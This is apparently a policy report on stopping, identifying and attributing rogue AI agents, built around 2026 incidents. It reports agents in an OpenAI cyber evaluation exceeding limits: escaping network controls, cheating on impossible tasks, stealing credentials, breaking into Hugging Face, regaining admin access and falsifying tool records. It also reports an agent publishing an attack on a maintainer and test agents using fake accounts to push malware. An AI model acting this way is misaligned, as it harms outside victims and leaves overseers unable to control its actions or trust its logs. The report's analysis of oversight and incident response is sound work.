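The number of actions an agent can take after someone decides to stop it is roughly its rate of action multiplied by the delay. For a real rate, consider the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which involved about 17,600 recorded actions in 108 hours:

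17,600 ÷ 108 ≈ 163 actions an hour

A token with an hour left could permit about 163 more actions if nobody revoked it. If the decision to stop the agent came at a random point in the token's one-hour life, the average would be about half that. These figures are only illustrative, because the rate comes from a group of agents that would not necessarily share one token. Activity can also come in bursts faster than the average rate, so the table includes a faster agent.

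| Longest delay | Actions at 163 an hour | Actions at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| One hour left on a token | 163 | 3,600 |
| Five minutes left on a token | 14 | 300 |
| 5.2 seconds, as in the gateway test | Fewer than 1 | About 5 |

Shorter token lifetimes greatly reduce the number of actions an agent can take after someone decides to disable it, but not the number it takes before then. If staff took two hours to notice an alert and disable the agent, it would already have taken about 326 actions at the slower rate. Cutting the token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes would reduce the worst-case total from 489 to 340.

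*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because a fast agent can do a lot before a short-lived credential expires. A credential limited to 50 operations stops working after the 50th, however fast the agent is. The limit would interrupt long legitimate tasks, and it offers little protection if a single operation can delete a database.

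### Stopping sub-agents

After an agent is stopped, any sub-agents still running, possibly at other companies, may hold credentials it passed to them. In October 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* described revoking credentials passed from agent to agent as a largely unsolved problem, especially where services check tokens without contacting the issuer.

The simplest rule is that revoking an agent's credential also invalidates every credential derived from it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes this as part of a contractual kill switch. Each service would then have to check that every earlier credential in the chain was still valid. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* notes that this check takes longer as the chain grows.

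The rule can also stop work that should continue. Suppose two customers' agents share a sub-agent that searches for flights. If one customer's agent misbehaves, shutting down the sub-agent would also interrupt the other customer's search. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes cancelling a single delegation. The sub-agent could continue while it had another valid authorisation, but would have to stop once it had none, even if it belonged to a different company.

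A sub-agent that continues to run for one customer must not finish work for the other. Zhu and Wang designed a procedure that separates the two and also deals with queued work. In simplified form:

1. The system that issued the original authorisation retires it, so nobody can issue new credentials under it.
2. Each provider involved sets a "fence", a check at the point where an action takes effect. The fence refuses anything that depends on the retired authorisation.
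3. Each provider lists the unfinished work. It closes each item, records that the action took effect before the fence was in place, or moves the item to another valid authorisation.
4. A coordinator compares the messages that providers sent with those they received, in case any were in transit.
5. The coordinator reports that the authorisation can cause no further actions, that it still can, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell.

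The fence matters because cancelling the task or retiring the authorisation doesn't stop work already in a queue. In the researchers' tests, a scheduled action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only retired the authorisation. The fence rejected the action in both runs that used one. These were small tests without real outside providers. A real shutdown would need every provider to take part, and if one gave no usable evidence, the coordinator would have to report that it couldn't tell whether the shutdown had worked. That report would still be more useful than assuming it had.

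### Halting in the middle of a task

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause harm. A booking agent might have paid for a non-refundable flight but not yet reserved the hotel. An agent moving customer records might have deleted them from the old database before finishing the copy to the new one. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that shutting down an agent in a high-stakes setting could cause significant economic loss.

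An operator can reduce this risk by dividing tasks into steps that are safe to stop between. The control would let the current step finish and block the next one. This is sensible if the agent is moving records and has started sending spam on the side, but the operator also needs a way to stop the agent immediately in case the current step is a payment to a scammer.

Restarting an agent also carries risks. In two of the frameworks Khan tested, both versions of the same design, resuming a paused run repeated an action completed before the pause, which could make a customer pay twice. Three other frameworks avoided this by recording completed work. Services can also prevent duplicate payments by giving each payment a unique number and refusing a second payment with the same number.

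Before restarting, the operator should fix whatever caused the problem, since a reloaded session keeps any malicious instructions the agent has read.

### Undoing what the agent did

Stopping an agent doesn't undo its earlier actions, but some services already offer rollbacks that can. Banks can void fraudulent payments, and social media companies can take down posts. Chan and colleagues suggest that operators of message systems for agents could also withdraw malicious messages that spread from one agent to another. Two users could agree in advance to reverse a transaction if an independent monitor found that one of their agents had manipulated the other.

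A rollback can harm people who relied on the original action. If Andrew's agent removed a customer from the gym's waiting list and someone else then got the last place in the class, restoring the list might mean taking that place away. Chan and colleagues note that merchants may resist rollbacks because demand would be harder to predict if customers could cancel orders at any time. Some harm also can't be rolled back. For example, a company can delete a leaked file from its own website, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it.

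Easy rollbacks could also lead users to watch their agents less closely, and developers to spend less on preventing mistakes, if someone else had to pay for the repairs. Chan and colleagues suggest making rollbacks part of an insurance policy, in which users pay a premium or a share of each loss. They leave open how people might abuse rollbacks. For example, a user could let an agent buy a digital product, copy the product and then claim that the agent had malfunctioned.

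### False alarms and malicious shutdowns

A control that stops harmful agents can also stop useful ones. A company could send an operator false complaints to get a competitor's shopping agent stopped during a sale. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could flood a reporting system with false reports to distract regulators from real incidents. Someone who stole an administrator's login could use a company-wide block to stop every agent the company relied on.

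Honest mistakes may be more common. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. Some products act without waiting for a person to decide. One from Trust3 AI can stop any agent whose security score falls below a set level, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*.

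How much evidence an operator needs before stopping an agent depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that an alert is correct, H the harm that stopping the agent would prevent, and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping is worthwhile on average if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives:

p > C ÷ (H + C)

Suppose that a harmful agent would cause $10,000 of damage. If a short pause costs a harmless user $20, pausing is worthwhile when the probability that the agent is harmful exceeds 0.2%. If ending the task costs $2,000 in lost work, that probability has to exceed about 17%. In the earlier example of a provider with a million sessions a day, 1.8% of alerts were correct, which would justify pausing the agent but not ending the task. The provider would still pause about 5,000 harmless sessions a day, so it would need a quick way to release them.

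Commercial shutdown controls include some protection against misuse. CrowdStrike says that only an authorised administrator can trigger its switch, and that the product records every use. MuleSoft requires a person to confirm each quarantine and logs who did so. For company-wide blocks, Microsoft recommends starting in a mode that reports which agents the block would affect without stopping them. That is good practice for a planned change, but it delays the block in an emergency. A company could rehearse the block, and require a second administrator's approval for any stop that affects hundreds of agents.

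These protections mostly work within one company. An operator that halts an agent by mistake can restart it and issue new credentials within minutes. But a shop that blocked the agent after receiving a warning may never learn that the warning was false, and its customers' agents could stay locked out until someone complains.

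## What happened when one company's agents broke into another company?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) describes this as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation on their own from start to finish. OpenAI both ran the agents and served their models, so it could have stopped them by ending the runs or by cutting off access to the models. But Hugging Face shut the agents out six days before OpenAI began to end the runs, and another day passed before either company knew whose agents they were.

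The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test on computers that should have had no direct internet access. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat.

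### From the first alert to the last shutdown

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last recorded action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). All times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to a port sweep. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
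| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal server that supplies software packages. It takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume, using a rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 9 July | Agents run commands in a workload belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company |
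| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
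| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations, and OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from running |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that all work using the main model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had found after 23 July |

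By the end, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to noze, they also gained access to five datasets of solutions to cybersecurity tests, but Hugging Face found no effect on the models and datasets it offers to customers.

### How long each step took

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first alert | First Hugging Face data taken | About 14 days |
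| First Hugging Face data taken | Last recorded action | 2 days 10 hours |
| First Hugging Face data taken | OpenAI's second July alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| That alert | OpenAI begins stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First Hugging Face data taken | Attribution to OpenAI | About 9 days |
| First Hugging Face data taken | Last shutdown | About 18 days |

Hugging Face was slow to notice the agents but quick to stop them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents' last action was that Monday afternoon, so Hugging Face probably shut them out within hours of detecting them. Most of the intrusion's two days and ten hours fell on a weekend, when nobody had yet put the evidence together.

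Several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced signals of the attack. According to noze, the system didn't raise their severity as it should have, so the signals weren't connected during the attack. Hugging Face says an AI-assisted system eventually connected them. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity two weeks before the breach and knew which evaluation was responsible, but let the run continue.

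Attribution took longer, 11 days, if the count starts from the compromise of the Modal customer on 9 July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story, reports evidence of activity from as early as 13 May, 68 days before the companies made the link. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers. The researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no sign that they had succeeded. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the May event, though the researchers thought the activity went beyond what the company had disclosed.

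### How the companies made the link

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's responders found that the agents had been keeping files in someone else's account at an outside storage service, using login details they had found online. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them.

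Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk by OpenAI. Hugging Face then reported two more matches. Its investigators had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

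The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because two unrelated intruders can steal the same credential. The hostname pointed to OpenAI, and the storage account showed that both companies were looking at the same intruder's workspace. The three together were strong evidence, although none of them was an agent identifier.

Hugging Face may have had some of this evidence for days without recognising its importance, since bot traffic can be blocked without anyone checking who sent it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 10 July some of the agents' requests to Hugging Face failed because they came from an OpenAI server and looked like bot traffic. On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model the intruder was using.

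### Working out which agents took part

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They estimate that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages through the package server, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

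Credentials did little to help OpenAI tell these agents apart. Before July, many research workloads had logged in to the package server with one shared credential, so the login did not identify which workload had done what. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. But Willison's timeline shows that the agents' next message board used part of the server that required no login, so giving each workload its own credential would not have identified the senders of those messages either.

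Wijk and colleagues instead traced messages to individual agents by searching about 1,300 transcripts. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credit from OpenAI, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

The agents also had trouble identifying one another. They posted under names they had chosen, and on 13 July one accidentally posted as another. Some then began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature showed only that the same key had signed earlier messages, and didn't connect the key to a particular OpenAI run.

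In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of what their tools did. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, though they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. An operator that relies on activity logs to determine what an agent did should keep a copy the agent can't alter.

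### Would signed identifiers have helped?

The agents would probably not have presented an OpenAI identifier to Hugging Face. OpenAI had no reason to set up request signing for a test that was not supposed to send any web requests to the open internet, and the agents had already got around OpenAI's network controls. They also used other people's tokens, so those users would have appeared in Hugging Face's records instead.

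Hugging Face could have refused all automated requests that lacked a valid signature. But few agents or scripts sign their requests yet, so this would have locked out many honest customers.

Even if every request had carried OpenAI's signature, Hugging Face would still have had to notice the intrusion before looking up who was responsible, and it shut the agents out soon after noticing. The signature would therefore have prevented little of the harm, though it would have allowed attribution up to seven days earlier, on 13 July instead of 20 July.

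OpenAI would have gained more, because if it had learned on 13 July that its agents were responsible, it could have ended the runs and cleaned up its systems before 19 July. On that day, agents using a different internal model found secrets that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access. They then compromised more of OpenAI's research systems.

Better identifiers inside OpenAI would have made the investigation easier, but they would probably not have changed the decision on 27 June, because staff already knew which evaluation had caused the alert.

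### Would a reputation record have helped?

A registry of agents would have contained no records of these agents, because OpenAI had just launched them. If Hugging Face had looked up the accounts they were using, it would have found the records of ordinary users. Any complaint about the intrusion would then have gone to those users, who were also victims.

A record of OpenAI's conduct as an operator would have been more relevant, but it could include only incidents that someone had traced to OpenAI. Wiedermann-Moeller did not find the May activity until September. Two people familiar with another case, involving malicious activity at the software package site RubyGems, told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned their agents were responsible only after an outside group had traced it to them.

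Quickly finding and cancelling exposed credentials might have done more good. At 09:41 on 10 July, agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. They first obtained Hugging Face's internal data 19 hours later. If someone had found and cancelled those tokens first, the agents would have had to look for others or open accounts of their own. That might only have delayed them, since OpenAI's agents had found six other exposed tokens in May.

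### Would a contact channel have helped?

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, three days before they connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was asking, as a customer, whether its data were safe, and apparently neither company considered that OpenAI's agents might be the intruders. A phone number or reporting address would not have fixed this, because the companies were already talking.

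It might have helped if Hugging Face had given the companies it worked with a list of the hostnames, outside accounts and stolen credentials in its evidence. OpenAI could then have searched its own records for matches. If Hugging Face already had the hostname by 17 July, the companies could have made the link that day. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but in time to stop the runs before agents compromised OpenAI's systems on the 19th.

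OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face much earlier. Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. If the team had found out which sites OpenAI's agents were visiting, OpenAI could have told Hugging Face that agents were using some of its users' exposed tokens.

Other services also depended on OpenAI to tell them what had happened. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that agents had used accounts on four outside services as part of the incident, and that it was notifying service owners as it found such cases. Some owners might never have noticed, because in two of the four accounts the agents only read data.

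Arranging access with model providers in advance could also help a company start analysing an attack sooner. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because these contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, and say AI analysis let them do in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams wider access to its models.

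### Would a faster stop have helped?

Stopping the run on 27 June, 14 days before the breach, would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The agents responsible came from later runs, which started after evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI would also have had to delay those runs or make them safer.

OpenAI responded to the outage on 5 and 6 July by taking the compromised server offline, revoking credentials, blocking the weakness the agents had used and starting again with a clean server. Agents had internet access again about 47 hours after the new server came online. The repairs had closed one route, but agents with impossible tasks still had reason to look for another.

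Some people at OpenAI had information that might have led to a longer pause. One team had seen agents using the message board in May, and the responders on 27 June had linked the port sweep to it. But OpenAI says that when the pause ended, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the board existed or how significant the communication between agents was. The information didn't reach them even though OpenAI owned all the systems involved and didn't need to trace anyone.

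The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face 76 hours after they regained internet access. If a monitor had flagged that access, OpenAI's new target of pausing dangerous activity within about an hour of flagging it would have left plenty of time to stop them.

There was much less time to respond after the breach began. Agents posted Hugging Face credentials to their message board within 26 minutes of first obtaining internal data, so a one-hour response would have been too late to keep those credentials secret. It would still have come more than ten hours before agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's systems. According to noze, agents took 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, the worst day, or about 320 an hour. That is nearly twice the average rate for the whole incident, so calculations based on the average understate how many actions agents could take before a slow response that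 day.

Stopping many of the agents did not end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of those on the message board stopped running at the same time, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but don't know which one. Recorded actions fell to 3,892 that day, partly because the attack had not produced the information the agents were looking for. But early on 13 July, nearly a day after the coordinators stopped, the remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's private code.

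Cutting off access worked better. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, one concluded that a service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that a token no longer worked. The investigators' study period ended that day, so their findings don't show whether the agents later tried to get back in.

OpenAI suffered the clearest harm from the delay in stopping the agents. On 19 July, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents stole credentials that gave them access to 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. Staff began stopping the runs nearly three hours after the theft. If they had paused the activity within an hour of the alert, the agents could not have taken those secrets.

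Responders still had work to do after the runs ended. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the models had used for messages. The last version of the main model's family stayed in use for six days after staff reported that all work with the family had stopped. OpenAI says this version received little traffic, which may be why staff missed it.

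### How strong is the evidence for OpenAI's new monitor?

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. If the breach is dated from when agents first obtained Hugging Face's data, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. Agents found the 14 tokens five hours after that time, so staff who responded promptly could probably have protected Hugging Face. They might not have protected the Modal customer, because agents had already entered that customer's workload on 9 July.

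OpenAI's reconstruction is useful evidence that the records contained detectable warning signs. It is much weaker evidence of how the monitor would perform in the next incident, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after this one, when it already knew what the agents had done. OpenAI also doesn't say how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged over the same period, which would affect how seriously staff took its alerts.

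Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim in the independent assessment. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave out the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. A more convincing test would run the monitor on a large, random sample of past evaluations and have outside reviewers judge the alerts it raised and the problems it missed.

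## Who can act when the agent belongs to someone else?

Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could end the runs. A victim's options depend largely on whether the victim and the agent's operator have agreed to any common rules. Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, a research organisation, distinguish three settings on this basis in their August 2026 report for the Australian government.

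### Three settings

In the simplest setting, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer's agents pass claims to one another. In the second, several organisations accept the same rules, as in an online marketplace where buyers' and sellers' agents negotiate. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no single authority covers them all.

| | One organisation | Shared rules | Open internet |
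|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see what agents do | The organisation, for all of them | Each member, for its own agents; a shared monitor can look for patterns across members | Each party, for its own side only |
| Who can identify an agent | The organisation, if each agent has its own credential and a named owner | Any member, if the group runs a shared identity system | Anyone, but only if the operator has chosen to identify it |
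| Where to report a problem | The agent's owner | The other member, or whoever runs the shared system | The platform, or the public |
| Who can stop an agent | The organisation | The member that runs it; the group can also shut it out of the shared system | Its operator, and sometimes its model provider; others can only refuse to deal with it |

An organisation that governs every agent in a workflow can let its staff pause the whole workflow, take away an agent's tools or switch to manual working. It can also plant known errors to check whether its reviewers catch them. Once another company's agent joins the workflow, the organisation can't inspect, test or halt everything that affects the result.

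Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in a marketplace. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can halt its own agent at once, but it can't make the seller cancel the order. Its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could also require a cooling-off period before deals become final, which would give the company time to notice the mistake.

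The open internet has no marketplace to settle the dispute, and nobody can require operators to identify their agents, keep logs or report incidents. An organisation can still treat every unknown agent as untrusted, limit what it can do, and decide in advance when to stop dealing with it. Halting an agent across several platforms would require companies to act together, and they have no forum for arranging that.

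Companies can easily misjudge which setting applies. For example, a company that builds a customer-service agent for people no longer governs the whole system once a customer sends their own agent. Reid and colleagues classify shared software projects as settings with shared rules, because contributors accept a licence, contribution rules and review by the project's maintainers. But those rules help only if someone can enforce them.

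### An operator nobody could find

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, requires a human in the loop for new code contributions. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, describes rejecting a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun in February 2026. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him on its own blog and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code.

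This was easy to notice without a monitor, but it was hard to find someone to contact. Days later the agent was still active on GitHub, the platform that hosts matplotlib's code, and Shambaugh reported that no one had claimed it. He publicly asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. He said the owner could stay anonymous, but asked them to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key on one of the agent's accounts.

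A reader showed Shambaugh how to collect the agent's public activity data. The data showed that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't reveal who ran the software.

The agent's GitHub account already served as an identifier, because the agent used it throughout and anyone could look up what the account had done. But Shambaugh had no link from the account to a person who would answer.

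The model providers weren't well placed to help either. The operator later said the agent switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did or could have stopped it alone.

GitHub had more power, because the agent used it for code, comments and the blog. It could presumably have suspended the account and stopped all three. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) says that maintainers can also limit code proposals to existing collaborators, or turn proposals off. Either setting would have kept the agent out of matplotlib, but not out of other projects, and would also have excluded honest newcomers. The agent had taken on a task that Shambaugh had set aside specifically for beginners.

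The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder. By then the agent had kept running for six days after publishing the attack. The operator claimed that they hadn't ordered the post or read it beforehand, and that they had responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

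Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which made its internal files unrecoverable. Those files might have shown whether the operator had told the agent to attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are one person's estimates, and the deleted files were the best evidence for checking them.

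Stopping the agent also didn't repair Shambaugh's reputation. He estimated that a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side.

### An operator that did not know

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had the opposite problem in July 2026. It could stop its agents quickly, but didn't know they were doing anything wrong.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the model providers' safety filters to measure what the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and created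 fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

People outside AISI noticed first. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). In response, the agent used another account to try to discredit him, so it was evidently still running when he gave the warning. The maintainer refused the code.

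Demir and the maintainer could talk to each other and report the accounts to GitHub. Nothing in the published reports suggests that they could have known a British government body was running the agent. GitHub could have closed the accounts, but it could not have stopped a process running on AISI's computers.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI discovered them on the morning of 28 July, when its security team's general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI says monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have caught the behaviour sooner.

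AISI had more responsibility for detection because some of the providers' filters were off. But an OpenAI spokesperson said there were ambiguities in what each side expected of tests with internet access, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

GitHub was most useful afterwards. AISI told GitHub what had happened, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had approached. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

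A warning from the project to AISI might have ended the activity earlier. But the fake accounts would have had to identify AISI, and an agent that invents people is unlikely to attach its operator's identifier to them. The platform could more realistically ask organisations that run such tests whether they recognise a suspicious account.

### What SAFE would add

The *open source maintainers* page of the public AI Incident Database lists both cases. Reid and colleagues point out that such databases capture harm only once it is public, so they rarely include failures that companies find internally. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would let companies report those failures in confidence.

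The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE on 4 August 2026, one week after the alliance formed. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the software company Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Alliance members have not necessarily agreed to follow the rules, which were only a draft.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes what SAFE's members would have to report:

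- An AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It continues to probe a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Under the draft, operators would also have to report certain near misses. They would have to report an incident even if the agent believed its target was simulated, though that belief might explain what happened. This matters for tests like AISI's, because AISI still couldn't say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

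Members would preserve the agent's prompts, a trace of its steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software around a model, which handles all this information, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

The draft also sets deadlines. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers.

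SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and guidance for responding to incidents. It also recommends independent governance so that no single company controls the findings. The foundation, which supports open-source projects, opened the draft for public comment on 4 August. SAFE does not appear to have started taking reports.

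These deadlines are better suited to learning from incidents than to stopping them. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, was over before a first report would have been due. Prompt notification could prevent further harm, but an operator can notify victims only once it knows its agent was responsible.

AISI's incident would probably have been reportable, at least as a near miss. The four business days after its discovery would have ended on Monday 3 August. AISI published its account the next day, well before SAFE's 30-day deadline for a public report. The attack on Shambaugh fits none of the three main categories, because the agent published it on its own blog and didn't need to break into anything. The agent's operator was also an anonymous individual, and SAFE would bind only its members.

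### Exchanges that already exist

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, probably runs the closest existing exchange among AI companies. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum has published little about individual exchanges, so it is hard to judge how much misuse they have prevented. The exchange also serves large AI developers, so a volunteer maintainer can't use it to find out whose agent has just attacked them.

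SAFE would be open to a wider group, including cloud companies, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, with government agencies as observers. It would focus on what went wrong in an incident, whereas a misuse exchange mainly helps companies recognise the same attacker or method elsewhere. Both kinds of information are useful because an agent's operator may not be an attacker, as AISI's case shows.

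Banking offers a more developed example. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The banks already knew one another and used common infrastructure, whereas SAFE would have to build much of that.

### Operators who do not respond

The most direct remedy for an unreachable operator is a registry like the one in Hadfield and colleagues' licence-plate design. Services could ask for more information as the stakes rise. A forum might only check that an identifier exists, while a bank might require proof of what the agent may do and for whom. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start with existing standards and no new legislation, but in August 2026 the registry was a design from a workshop, not a working system.

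A registry would let people contact an agent's operator, but it could not force the operator to act. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the complaints and left the agent running. Reid and colleagues suggest time limits that automatically shut down sub-agents that nothing is supervising any longer. A similar limit could stop an agent that its operator had forgotten, but not one that its operator was still watching. Victims therefore also need someone else to turn to, such as the platform or the company that rents out the server. GitHub's work with AISI shows that a platform can do part of this job, though in that case the operator had asked for help.

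### Self-hosted models

Model providers can't help when a person runs both an agent and its model on their own computer. Shambaugh found that safety filters often kept commercial chatbots from even researching his case, but noted that such filters don't apply to open models on personal computers.

The best available remedy is to check agents when they do something consequential, since that works wherever the model runs. Companies already do this, but only for payments. In January 2026, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, which lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase.

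Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents should also have to identify themselves to rent AI chips. This requirement would cover people who run models on rented computers, but not those who own the hardware. Neither payment checks nor chip rental rules would have stopped an agent from publishing a blog post.

### Liability and confidential logs

A company that reports its own agent's misconduct may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. SAFE offers no safe harbour, or legal protection, for those who report. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That is encouraging, but Nvidia sponsors SAFE, and no company had yet had to submit a damaging report.

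Safe harbours have worked in aviation. SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them to NASA within ten days. A similar rule for agents could prevent fines based on prompt, honest reports while leaving victims free to claim compensation. Without one, companies have the strongest reason to stay silent about their most serious incidents, which others most need to hear about.

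Legal protection wouldn't solve the confidentiality problem. The records that SAFE asks members to keep could contain customers' messages, trade secrets and working passwords. Hadfield and colleagues propose an escrow for records that link agents to people, though they describe no trial of it. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive data and release all or part of it only through a legal process after an agent has caused harm. If an agent's logs also went into escrow as it worked, its operator couldn't destroy them by deleting a server.

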